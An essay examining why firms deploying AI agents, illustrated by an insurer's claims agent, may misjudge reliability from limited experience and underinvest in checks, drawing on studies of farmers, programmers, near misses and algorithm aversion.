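A deployer also has to generalise within its own site, from tasks it has seen an AI system do to tasks it hasn't. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people do this. They describe the rule people follow as a "human generalisation function", which takes a question and the model's answer to it and gives a person's belief that the model will answer another question correctly.

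Such beliefs matter because they affect what people use a model for, which a benchmark score doesn't reflect. In use, performance is:

Σ h(x) × t(x)

Here t(x) is 1 if the model answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and h(x) is the share of its work that consists of question x. People choose h, and their choice depends on what they have seen the model do.

A more capable model can therefore be less accurate in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and a second that can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user of the first model soon learns to give it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. A user who sees the second solve a hard calculus problem will naturally assume that it can do easier ones. If that user gives it equal amounts of all three kinds of work, it will get a third of its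 answers wrong.

To measure how people generalise, the researchers recruited participants online and asked how likely a language model was to answer a given question correctly. They then showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked whether they would change their estimate. The questions came from 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and logical puzzles. For most pairs of questions picked at random, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that would change people's minds. They collected 18,972 responses in total.

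People's inferences were consistent enough for a fairly small language model to predict them. Larger models matched people's expectations better than smaller ones when the stakes were low, but worse when the stakes were high. In high-stakes cases, models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them. People became too confident in the largest models after seeing a few good answers.

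The participants judged unnamed models from single answers to exam-style questions, and a claims manager who has worked with an agent for a month should do better. The models in the study are also long out of date. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but Kelly and colleagues found with an exam of easy questions that a model that answers a question correctly can still fail on a second attempt or a close variant. Kelly and colleagues didn't test whether people have become better at guessing where models will fail.

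The insurer could be misled if the agent succeeds at a task that looks harder than the work the insurer plans to hand over. If the agent correctly settles a complicated claim for a flooded restaurant, the managers may stop worrying about claims for stolen bicycles. But a bicycle claim might be harder for the agent if the evidence is a photograph of a crumpled receipt and the restaurant claim came with a clear report from a loss adjuster.

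### When the product changes

Suppose the insurer finds another insurer with similar customers, policies and staff that has tested the agent carefully on ordinary claims. The result still holds only for the version tested. Epic's two sepsis models share a name and a purpose but use different algorithms and perform differently at the same hospital. In August 2025, 95 health-care organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the old one. A hospital that asked another how well "the Epic sepsis model" worked could easily have received an accurate answer about the wrong version.

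An update can do harm even when it makes a system better on average. Suppose the old agent gets 50 of every 1,000 claims wrong, nearly all of them storm claims, and the insurer has staff check every storm claim. The new agent gets only 30 wrong, but 20 of those are bicycle claims that the old one handled correctly. If the staff catch every mistake on storm claims, almost no errors get through with the old agent, but 20 get through with the new one because the insurer still checks only storm claims. By Vafa and colleagues' argument, people who see the improvement may also start giving the agent work it can't do.

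Unfavorable test results also go out of date. The 2021 test was a good reason to distrust the first sepsis model, but a hospital that rejected the second because of that test would have turned down a much better product.

Outside tests can lag behind even infrequent updates. The Michigan test came out three years after Epic released the first version, and the first large test of the second version across several health systems came out about four years after that version's release. The vendor of a claims agent built on a commercial language model may replace that model several times in that span. The insurer could rerun a fixed set of its own past claims after each change, if the vendor discloses the change. At the Ohio call centre, the visitors couldn't try the translation tool on their first visit because the company was updating the software.

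A matched example can also go out of date without any update if the insurer's own claims change, such as when customers start sending videos instead of photographs.

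## What a firm learns about reliability from its own use

An insurer that has used a claims agent for a year has results from its own customers, policies and staff, so it no longer has to judge whether other insurers' results apply to it. But under premise 4, this experience will not correct an optimistic belief about the agent's reliability, because people will recognise too few failures.

A firm learns about common and obvious failures quickly from its own use. If an insurer's AI agent rejects every claim that arrives with a video, angry customers will tell the insurer within days. But a firm can use a system for years and still be wrong about how reliable it is, and research on farmers and programmers suggests several ways this can happen.

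### A clean record of 300 claims

Suppose the agent handled 300 claims in the insurer's four-week trial and made no mistakes. The managers still couldn't rule out a failure rate of about 1%, which would mean about 500 failures a year on 50,000 claims. This estimate comes from a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If n tasks chosen at random produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

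To see where the 3 comes from, let p be the chance that the agent fails on any one claim. If failures are independent, the chance of getting through n claims without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The rule finds the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The rule gets its name because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the failure rate were above 1%, 300 claims would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. A trial of that size with no failures is consistent with a true rate of zero, but also with one as high as about 1%.

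The calculation assumes that staff would have noticed every failure. If they notice only a share d of failures, the limit rises to 3/(n × d), so a team that notices half of them can rule out only rates above 2%, or 1,000 failures a year. The calculation also assumes that the trial claims were a random sample of the year's claims. The insurer ran its trial in a quiet spring, and if no storm claims came in, it learned nothing about how the agent handles them.

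Longer use helps a great deal, provided someone keeps checking. After 50,000 checked claims without a failure, the limit falls to about three failures a year. But if staff check only 300 claims and the other 49,700 go through unread, the limit stays at about 1%. Counting near misses, such as a wrong payment that a bank happened to reject, would give the insurer more to learn from.

Short trials can mislead most of the firms that run them, even if the results are accurate on average. If the agent's true failure rate is one in 1,000 claims, 74% of insurers that test it on 300 claims will see no failures. The others will see at least one, so they will measure a failure rate more than three times the true rate.

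People who learn from experience also tend to give rare events too little weight. In 2004 the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and three colleagues asked students to choose between a sure loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average, and 36% of the students who read these odds took it. Among students who instead had to learn the odds by clicking on two buttons as often as they liked before choosing, 72% took it. They typically clicked about 15 times in all, and someone who tries the risky button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss.

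In other experiments, people got feedback on every choice over many rounds and still underweighted rare outcomes, partly because they relied on the most recent results. A claims manager may likewise forget a bad week after six good months. But a firm can keep records, and a manager who reads the failure rate in them is more like the students who read the odds.

### Eighteen years of growing seaweed

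More experience doesn't help people who never look at what affects their results. In *Learning Through Noticing*, Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014) studied seaweed farmers in the Nusa Penida district of Indonesia, who had grown the crop for 18 years on average. The farmers cut the last harvest into pieces called pods, tie them to lines in shallow water and harvest them 35 to 40 days later. Nearly all of the 489 farmers surveyed could say how far apart they set their lines, but 86% could not say how big their pods were, and 87% would not guess what size was best.

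The researchers then ran trials on the plots of 117 of these farmers. Sixty-five farmers cut their pods as usual, and research staff sorted the pods into small, medium and large and planted each size on separate lines. The typical farmer in this group could have earned an estimated 7% more by always using the best of the three sizes. The other 52 farmers tried a wider range of sizes, and their typical estimated gain was 38%. Farmers did pay attention to the distance between pods, but these 52 had little to gain from changing it. For 80% of them, the better of the two distances tested was 15 centimetres, about what most already used.

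For years, farmers had cut pods of many sizes without noticing, which gave them evidence about how pod size affected their results. The trial gave them more evidence of the same kind. They watched or helped with the planting, weighing and harvesting, but the size of the pods they used did not detectably change afterwards. Research staff later gave each farmer a table of results from their own plot, showing which pod size had earned the most, and discussed it with them. About two months after that, the average size of the pods they used, initially roughly 100 grams, had increased by about 7 grams relative to that of farmers who had not taken part.

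That change is modest and only weakly significant, and the income gains are forecasts based on trial yields. The table also came with a recommendation, so some farmers may have followed advice instead of learning from their data. But in the first survey, only about 10% of farmers said they would change their methods because a government or charity told them to, while about 40% said they would respond to results from other plots.

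Hanna and colleagues explain the farmers' behaviour with a model in which the yield, after costs, depends on many choices at once:

yield = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_N(x_N) + luck

Each x is a choice, such as pod size or spacing, and each f is the effect of that choice. Noticing a choice takes effort, so farmers attend only to those that seem likely enough to matter. Someone who thinks pod size almost certainly makes no difference will not measure or remember it, and so will never see the evidence that it does. The resulting loss can be far larger than the effort of attending to it.

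An insurer's staff know from years of handling claims what leads people to make mistakes, such as unusual policies or a Friday-afternoon backlog. The agent may handle both well but make mistakes when a file contains two documents with different dates. If nobody records which files have mismatched dates, the insurer can process 50,000 claims without discovering the pattern, even though all the evidence is on its own servers. In an extension of the model, experience with a related technology can make people more likely to miss such a pattern, because they keep looking at whatever mattered before.

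The farmers in the seaweed study did worst on the choice they couldn't describe. This suggests that managers could ask their staff what share of claims arrive with blurred photographs, conflicting dates or text in another language, and start by investigating the questions nobody can answer.

### Blaming the fertiliser

People can learn the wrong lesson even from a failure that everyone notices if they blame the wrong thing for it. Many farmers in East Africa believe that much of the fertiliser in local shops is counterfeit or adulterated. *Misattribution prevents learning* (Hoel, Michelson and colleagues, 2024) cites multiple studies that found that nearly all of it was of good quality. Farmers can keep distrusting the fertiliser even after using it many times.

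Some evidence supports the farmers' distrust. Researchers who bought supplies in Ugandan markets found about 30% of the nitrogen missing from urea, a common fertiliser, and estimated that less than half of the hybrid maize seed was genuine. But farmers in Tanzania also distrust urea, even though tests there found it at or near its advertised strength.

Farmers have difficulty judging fertiliser by a poor harvest because the harvest has many possible causes. In the University of Illinois' *Tanzania farmers distrust fertilizer quality, are less willing to pay for it*, Michelson explains that a farmer may have applied the fertiliser at the wrong time or used too little, or the rain may have failed. Much of the fertiliser on sale also looks bad, with dirt or clumps in it, which gives farmers another reason to suspect it.

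Suppose good fertiliser still leaves a farmer with a poor harvest in three years out of ten, because of drought or late planting, and bad fertiliser does so in five years out of ten. A farmer who thinks the local fertiliser is equally likely to be good or bad then has three poor harvests in ten years. If the farmer knows these rates, the estimated chance that the fertiliser is bad should fall from 50% to 31%. If the farmer instead thinks that good fertiliser leads to a poor harvest only one year in ten, each poor harvest looks like strong evidence against the fertiliser. The estimate then rises to 67% after the same ten years, and another ten years like these would raise it further.

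Hoel and colleagues conclude that fertiliser is a credence good, meaning a product whose quality buyers can't reliably judge even after using it. They recommend that governments support quality assurance for such products instead of expecting buyers to learn.

The farmers' case supports only part of premise 4. It shows that a mistaken belief can survive years of use, but these farmers are too pessimistic, so it doesn't show that the belief will be optimistic. An insurer could err in either direction. Managers who distrust the agent may blame it for overpaying a roof claim when the real cause was an old price list that staff had uploaded, while those who trust it may blame a customer's confusing paperwork for the agent's own mistake.

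### Programmers who thought they were faster

People can also misjudge work they have just done. In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran an experiment with 16 experienced programmers. The abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, describes 246 tasks from software projects the programmers had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI.

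METR (2026) reports that programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. Time is easier to judge than reliability because it can be read from a clock.

The slowdown did not reappear in a second METR experiment, which began in August 2025 with later tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten programmers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, although neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because many programmers refused to take part or held back the tasks they most wanted to do with AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held tasks back. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI, and another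 compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

This reluctance would be a problem for any firm that wanted to learn from experience. Once an insurer has given all its small claims to an agent, it has no similar claims handled by people for comparison. The staff who used to do the work may also have left or be out of practice.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and managers, in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimate of the increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

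METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff knew about the 2025 experiment and had adjusted their estimates for it. They might also have adjusted too much, or do work that AI helps with less.

Later in the year, for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave all participants eight hours to speed up the same program, which gives an AI model extra training. People using Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. A fixed task prevents participants from holding back particular work, but everyone in this pilot used AI, so the results don't show how much faster they were than people working without it.

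In its survey report, METR said it knew of only one study, the 2025 experiment, that had compared people's estimates with measured results for the same people. That experiment is good evidence that capable professionals can badly misread their own experience, but weak evidence that most users of today's systems do.

### What the work logs showed

A firm that keeps and studies good records of its own use can learn from them without relying on anyone's impressions. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed logs of about 300 million work events at 718 firms, using differences in when the firms adopted AI programming tools to estimate the tools' effects. After firms adopted AI agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pieces of code for review. But the number of software tasks they finished rose by a small, statistically insignificant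 amount, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%.

Much of the explanation was in the reviews, where colleagues took longer to check the code, left more comments and sent a larger share back for revision. The reviewers could see what was wrong with the code better than a programmer who looked only at the amount written, which would have made the agents seem a great success.

InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers a survey by Atlassian, which sells software to programming teams. The share of programmers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, even though the tools improved. Experience may have made programmers more realistic, though some of the time they saved writing code may have gone into correcting it. Engineering leaders reported spending more time than programmers managing and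 correcting what AI produced, so the people who save time may not be the ones who see the most mistakes.

For *Making Sense of AI Limitations*, Übellacker (2025) interviewed seven experts who had helped organisations introduce AI. They described people becoming more realistic about AI after encountering its limits first-hand, mainly where colleagues shared what they had found. They also described people coming to trust AI more. Seven interviews with practitioners can't show how common such learning is, but they suggest that seeing AI fail doesn't necessarily discourage people from using it.

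An organisation can also test AI directly on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six models real tasks from its staff's work. None of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, not even the two that rank highest on its index of AI capabilities. Epoch AI specialises in evaluating models, so this shows what a careful deployer can find out rather than what deployers ordinarily find out.

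### Three seasons of trials

Farming provides some of the best evidence that people can learn from their own trials. The Kenyan fertiliser trials that Laajaj and colleagues used to estimate ordinary yields also gave farmers a chance to learn. *The Complexity of Multidimensional Learning in Agriculture* (Laajaj and Macours, 2024) followed ten farmers in each of 96 villages over six seasons. In 48 of the villages, chosen at random, the farmers were invited to host trials on their own land for three consecutive seasons. Each trial had six small adjacent plots, one a control and the other five with different combinations of modern inputs, such as fertiliser.

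The farmers' know-how grew quickly, and they gradually used more of the trial methods on the rest of their land. Yet their estimated profits fell at first. A farmer who changes one input often has to change others too. Laajaj and Macours cite research on Indian farmers who adopted genetically modified Bt cotton and lost money because they did not realise they should use less pesticide. Farmers in the Kenyan trials likewise made new mistakes by combining inputs and methods that didn't go together. These mistakes tended to be more common among the more skilled farmers, who experimented most. The effect on profits improved over the six seasons, and by the last one it was positive for the less skilled farmers.

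This counts against a strong version of premise 4, because farmers' own experience did improve what they knew. But they had an agronomist beside them and a control plot for comparison. Even with that help, only the more skilled farmers' decisions to use an input closely followed how well it had done in their own trials. The less skilled farmers tended to adopt inputs one or two seasons later.

An insurer that introduces an agent also has to change other things, such as which claims staff check and how they word the instructions. It may lose money in the first few months because it hasn't yet worked these out, and wrongly conclude that the agent is no good. If the vendor replaces the underlying model every few months, the insurer may have to start again before it has finished.

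### Failures that nobody reports

Whether a firm learns of a failure depends heavily on whom it harms. Customers have a reason to complain when the agent refuses a valid claim, but to keep quiet when it overpays them. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 500 claims a year and overpays another 500. If 200 of the refused customers complain and ten of the overpaid ones report the error, about 95% of the errors managers hear about will be refusals. If they then tell the agent to be more generous, complaints will fall and the managers will think it has become more reliable, even though overpayments will have risen.

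Other failures are silent for technical reasons. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, sort AI failures into 11 layers, from hardware and power supply up to the reasoning of agents. A fault in one layer can cause harm in another without setting off any alarm. Faulty memory in a hospital's computer can distort the analysis of an MRI scan and lead to a wrong diagnosis. Monitoring is one of the layers, because monitoring tools can miss a failure or raise so many alerts that staff start to ignore them. Lin and Zhang also propose scoring how well an organisation's people recognise the risks in each layer. Their awareness matters because a firm is unlikely to check for a failure that nobody there has thought of.

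The insurer could find hidden errors by having experienced staff decide a random sample of claims again without seeing the agent's decisions. If there were 1,000 errors in 50,000 claims, a sample of 1,000 claims would contain about 20, split roughly evenly between refusals and overpayments. Managers would then see that complaints had given them a skewed view of the errors. Checking and monitoring are far from universal even in hospitals, as the survey by Everson and colleagues showed.

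Random checks work less well for errors that staff can't recognise either, such as a payment on a skilfully faked receipt. They also tend to miss rare but ruinous mistakes. If the agent handles 50,000 claims a year and makes a ruinous mistake on five of them, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of including none of the five. To learn about such a mistake before it happens, the insurer would have to test for it or hear about it from another insurer.

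## Whether optimism about reliability leads to too little precaution

According to premise 5, a firm that overrates an AI system will take too few precautions. But a mistaken belief changes what a firm does only if it changes which precautions look worth the money. An insurer can badly overrate its claims agent and come to no harm if it checks the payments anyway. Firms also skip precautions for reasons unrelated to their beliefs about reliability.

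### How much care is worth buying

Economists who study accidents usually treat care as something a firm buys until a little more of it would cost more than it saved. The firm chooses its spending on precautions, x, to make this total as small as possible:

x + p × g(x) × L

Here p is the firm's estimate of the chance of failure without precautions, L is what a failure would cost, and g(x) is the share of the risk that remains after the firm spends x on precautions. The total is the spending on precautions plus the loss the firm still expects.

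Suppose each extra dollar removes the same small fraction, k, of whatever risk remains. Then g(x) = e^(−kx), and the best amount to spend is:

x = ln(kpL) / k if kpL is more than 1, and otherwise 0

The first dollar of precaution saves kpL dollars. If kpL is less than one, the firm should spend nothing. Above that point, spending rises with the believed risk, but slowly, because each dollar removes less risk than the one before.

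Many precautions are a single purchase that a firm either makes or skips. Suppose a failure would cost the insurer $500,000, and a $40,000 control, such as having staff check large payments, would halve the chance of one. In the earlier example of 100 firms, 20% had a failure with their agent, but someone who took the published cases at face value would have put the rate at 1.6%. At 20%, the insurer's expected loss is $100,000, so the control saves $50,000 and is worth buying. At 1.6%, the expected loss is $8,000, so the control seems to save only $4,000 and the insurer skips it.

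The control pays for itself at any failure rate above 16%. An insurer that estimated the rate at 17% would be too optimistic but would still buy the control, while one that estimated it at 15% would not buy it. Optimism can therefore have no effect on precaution until it lowers the estimated failure rate below the break-even point.

If the insurer could buy the same kind of protection in any amount, it would spend about $31,700 if it knew the true rate and nothing if it believed the rate was 1.6%. The gap grows with the cost of a failure. If a failure would cost $5 million, an insurer that knew the true rate would spend about $165,000. An insurer that believed the 1.6% figure would spend about $18,800 and think it had cut its expected loss to $58,000, when the true expected loss would still be about $721,000.

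The insurer can also be wrong about how well a precaution works. The procedure in *READY or Not* for choosing the cheapest adequate oversight relies on an assumed accuracy for human reviewers. Lowering that accuracy from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases needing review by 23 percentage points. An insurer that overrates its reviewers could send them too few claims even if it judges the agent correctly.

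### Mistaken beliefs, harm to others and haste

Suppose the insurer knows that the failure rate is 20%, but $350,000 of the $500,000 loss would fall on policyholders whose valid claims the agent refused. The control would save the insurer only $15,000, so it would have no financial reason to spend $40,000 on it. It would buy the control only if it bore at least 80% of the loss.

Competition can have the same effect. If setting up the control delayed the launch by two months, and the insurer expected to lose $30,000 of business to faster rivals as a result, the control's total cost would be $70,000. That is more than the $50,000 it would save, even if the insurer bore the whole loss. If all its rivals had to wait as well, the delay might cost it nothing.

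Telling these last two insurers the true failure rate would change nothing, because they already know it. That information helps only a firm that has skipped the control because it underrates the risk. Making the first insurer pay for harm to its customers would deal with its problem, and a rule that applied to every competitor would deal with the second insurer's.

The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues thought harm to others was a general problem with AI. They judged AI users and the public most vulnerable to its risks, but held general-purpose developers and governance bodies mostly responsible for addressing them. The report calls this kind of mismatch a form of moral hazard. The experts also rated competitive dynamics among the most severe of 24 risks, averaging 3.49 out of 5. But the survey defined that risk as a race between developers or states, so the rating is only indirect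 evidence about whether insurers rush to keep up with one another.

It is hard to tell from a firm's conduct why it takes little precaution. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 companies that make AI products and belong to a start-up accelerator's network. About 70% left testing to developers as a side task, 18.5% had dedicated testers, and 11.1% relied entirely on feedback from users after launch. These companies may think their products hardly ever fail, but they may equally be short of money, in a hurry, or confident that their customers will bear the losses from failures.

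Light checking may be reasonable. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, considers whether the cost of checking limits the use of AI more than the frequency of errors does. Staff can compare a policy number with the original document in seconds, so a tool that copies such details can save money even if they check everything. Checking whether an AI agent judged a disputed claim fairly takes almost as long as judging the claim. An insurer might therefore check the policy numbers and leave many of the judgements unchecked, even if it estimated both error rates accurately.

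### What people do when nothing has gone wrong

Suppose the insurer's agent orders a $40,000 payment to the wrong account, and the bank rejects it because the account happens to be closed. The managers could take this as a warning or as a sign that such mistakes turn out to be harmless.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that people tend to regard near misses as successes. They asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss. Ratings were similar for the near miss and the success, but significantly different for the failure.

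In later experiments, people who knew about near misses chose a riskier option. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley presented data on failures and added a paragraph about near misses for everyone except the comparison group. The people who read it felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

This does not fit well with the model of care, in which a manager who still puts the failure rate at 20% should buy the control. If care depends partly on how safe people feel, a year without incidents could make the insurer careless even if the failure rate in its risk register stays the same. That supports the view that uneventful use reduces precaution, but it also means giving managers the correct failure rate may not be enough to restore precaution.

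A firm's priorities affect how many near misses its staff notice. Peter Madsen, a business professor who has studied NASA since the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, found with colleagues that people recognised more near misses when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency. People also recognised more when the project's importance was emphasised, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. An insurer that bought its agent to clear a backlog has probably been stressing efficiency. Haste can therefore lead a firm to overestimate its agent's reliability as well as to skip precautions.

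The timing of a warning also matters. In *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, Barron, Leider and Stack (2008) had 62 students choose 100 times between two unmarked buttons. One button always paid 10 cents. The other paid 13 cents but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $15. Some students read a warning about this risk before they started, and the others read it after 50 choices. Over the last 50 choices, when everyone had seen the warning, those who read it late chose the risky button 19% more often.

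That difference was only marginally significant, and it excludes four students who lost the $15. The risky button was also the better bet, worth about 11.5 cents a press on average, so the students who kept pressing it were not making a costly mistake. But someone who weighed the evidence properly would respond the same way whether the warning came before or after the safe results. Four further experiments supported the conclusion that an early warning has more effect.

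Barron, Leider and Stack describe a similar pattern with cisapride, a drug for stomach problems. After American regulators ordered a prominent warning on its label in 1995, use fell by 17% among first-time users but rose by 2% among repeat users. Repeat users may have had good reason to think the drug suited them, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. An insurer that learns of a failure mode before launch may respond more strongly than an insurer that learns of it after a good year.

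Computer security offers a closer parallel to the insurer's control. *The impact of variability and prechoice experience on taking safety measures* (Aharonov‐Majar, Rajivan and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which people ran a simulated system for 20 periods of ten trials each. They could give up 10 points to install an update that removed the risk of a security failure, which would make them lose 100 points. In some versions the update was occasionally free, which gave people a reason to put it off, although the best strategy was to install it at the first opportunity. Telling people that automatic updates existed made them install fewer themselves, but this effect disappeared with experience. A new deployer might likewise test less because it assumes that the vendor will fix any faults.

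### Beliefs and checking among people who use AI

No study seems to have measured what deployers believe about an AI system's failure rate and related those beliefs to how much they test the system or review its work. The closest evidence comes from individual users, theoretical models and surveys of what firms do.

Users report checking more when they see more risk. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified a language model's answers, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. Their decisions depended partly on how likely they thought an error was and how much it would matter, which correspond to p and L in the model. One participant reported checking more when an error would have a bigger impact, and when an answer seemed illogical or was hard to judge from their own knowledge. People may well check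 less often than they say.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) observed behaviour directly by asking people to judge whether an AI system's answers were correct. Those who trusted the system more accepted more of its answers, with a correlation of 0.57. The study did not vary trust at random, so some people may have come to trust the system because its answers looked right to them.

Accepting an answer is also different from failing to check it, since a careful person can check an answer before accepting it. Several of the experiments listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) recorded whether people relied on AI that made mistakes, but not whether they verified its answers. Such experiments can show that people who expect fewer errors use AI more, but not that they take less care when they use it, which Premise 5 also requires.

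*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) makes that prediction explicitly. It assumes that people combine the reliability someone has told them about with the reliability they have seen:

perceived reliability = (κ × stated reliability + number seen to be right) / (κ + number seen)

People give the stated figure as much weight as κ observed cases. Suppose the vendor says its agent is 98% reliable, and a claims handler gives that figure the weight of 100 cases. After seeing the agent get 90 out of 100 claims right, the handler would put its reliability at 94%. The theory predicts that people check less when they perceive the agent as more reliable or when checking takes more effort, and more when they are confident in their own judgement. An experiment could prove the theory wrong by finding that people who rate an assistant as less reliable do not check it more.

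Even a small error in estimating reliability can matter in such models. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), workers decide whether to do a task themselves or give it to an AI system that succeeds 65% of the time. Workers who think it succeeds 70% of the time may rely on it too much. Those who think it succeeds 60% of the time do more work by hand, which prevents some harmful delegation but also loses some of the benefit of AI.

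Many firms that run agents do take precautions. In a survey for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 74% of practitioners had people check agents' output, and 52% used another language model as a judge. Some of the teams interviewed sent cases to an expert when the judge's confidence was low, and also checked a random sample of high-confidence cases. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) adds that 68% of the agents in that study ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Practitioners considered reliability their biggest development problem and deliberately limited what agents could do alone.

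Premise 5 would predict this for teams that think their agents are unreliable. But the survey did not compare them with teams that think their agents are reliable. People who develop agents also see many more failures than an insurer that has read three case studies. Agents have become much more capable since the survey, so firms may have relaxed those limits, with or without good reason.

### Whether bad news makes firms give up on AI

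A firm that learns the true failure rate might abandon the agent instead of using it more carefully. Suppose the agent saves the insurer $150,000 a year in staff time, and the $500,000 loss has a 20% chance of happening in any year. The insurer gains an average of $60,000 a year with the control and $50,000 without it. Compared with using the agent with the control, an optimistic insurer that skips the control is $10,000 a year worse off, and one that gives up the agent after hearing about the failures is $60,000 a year worse off.

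Giving up the agent would be right if it saved only $80,000. The insurer would then lose $10,000 a year even with the control. But if it believed the failure rate was 1.6%, it would expect to gain $72,000 without the control. Optimism can lead a firm to deploy a system that it should not use at all, and in that case fair information about failures ought to discourage the firm.

Experiments suggest that people may overreact. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to predict outcomes such as how well students had done on a business degree. Participants could earn money from either their own predictions or a statistical model's. Some first saw how the model had performed on 15 other students.

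The model did better than people in all five of the paper's studies. In the business-school task, people's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's, and in a task about airline traffic they were almost twice as large. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had just seen it beat a person. Seeing the model's mistakes consistently lowered their confidence in it, but seeing larger human mistakes did not consistently lower their confidence in people.

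Participants had to either use the model for every prediction or not use it at all. A deployer usually has other options, such as letting staff overrule the agent. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, let some people change a model's forecasts in a similar task. People were told that the model's forecasts of students' test scores were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they could not change the forecasts, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did. People who could make changes also earned more, because more of them used the model.

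Firms that hear about failures may therefore keep using AI if they can keep some control over it. But in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people were about as willing to use the model when they could make only tiny changes as when they could make large ones. A manager might be just as reassured by an "approve" button that staff press without reading the claim, and the insurer would then keep using the agent with little more protection than before.

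More recent work suggests that aversion to AI is fairly weak on average. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from about 76,000 consumers and found an average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations, though it varied a lot with the context. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* describes another analysis, of more than 160 studies, which found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task does not call for personal treatment. An insurer that hears about failures in its AI agents might therefore keep the one that handles windscreen claims but drop the one that deals with bereaved families.

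Professional training does not necessarily prevent people from rejecting correct advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and respondents from West Point, the American military academy, identified aircraft with help from an AI system. The two groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 45.1% for the public and 44.4% for the West Point respondents.

People seem to react less sharply to a generative AI tool's errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

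Bids would have fallen from 45 cents to 25 if participants had expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they had seen and had cared only about the average payoff. They fell much less, although participants also had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do so. A fivefold increase in visible errors didn't make them give up on the tool. Participants couldn't check the tool's work, so the experiment can't show whether they would have used it more carefully.

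### When someone else insists on care

A firm's beliefs matter less if someone else requires it to be careful. A business partner might insist that a person approve every payment above $10,000, or a regulator might require a test before launch. The firm then has to take the precaution even if it is optimistic, indifferent to its customers or in a hurry.

Courts can also make firms pay for harm to others. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) mentions a German case against Google over false answers in its AI-generated search summaries. Google argued that users knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly, but the court rejected this defence in 2026, finding that nothing in the content indicated that it was unreliable. If other courts take the same view, an insurer could not rely on its customers' general wariness of AI as a defence. Even then, it would underestimate its legal bills if it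 underestimated how often the agent fails.

Compulsory precautions can be ineffective. Staff who must approve every large payment may still not read the claim, especially if they think the agent is nearly always right. *Verification Learning Theory* distinguishes tasks in which people can copy the AI's answer from tasks that they cannot complete without checking. The insurer could, for example, make staff enter the amount on the receipt before showing them the agent's figure. Their confidence in the agent would then matter much less, provided they did the task honestly.

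Heavy penalties can backfire too. In *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors*, Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues (2020) had people choose among three options, two of them risky. In the first experiment, a moderate tax on the more attractive risky option made people's choices safer, but a high tax made them less safe. One plausible reason is that a high tax drives people to the untaxed risky option. If regulators made approved claims agents very expensive to run, some insurers' staff might paste claims into an ordinary chatbot with no checks.

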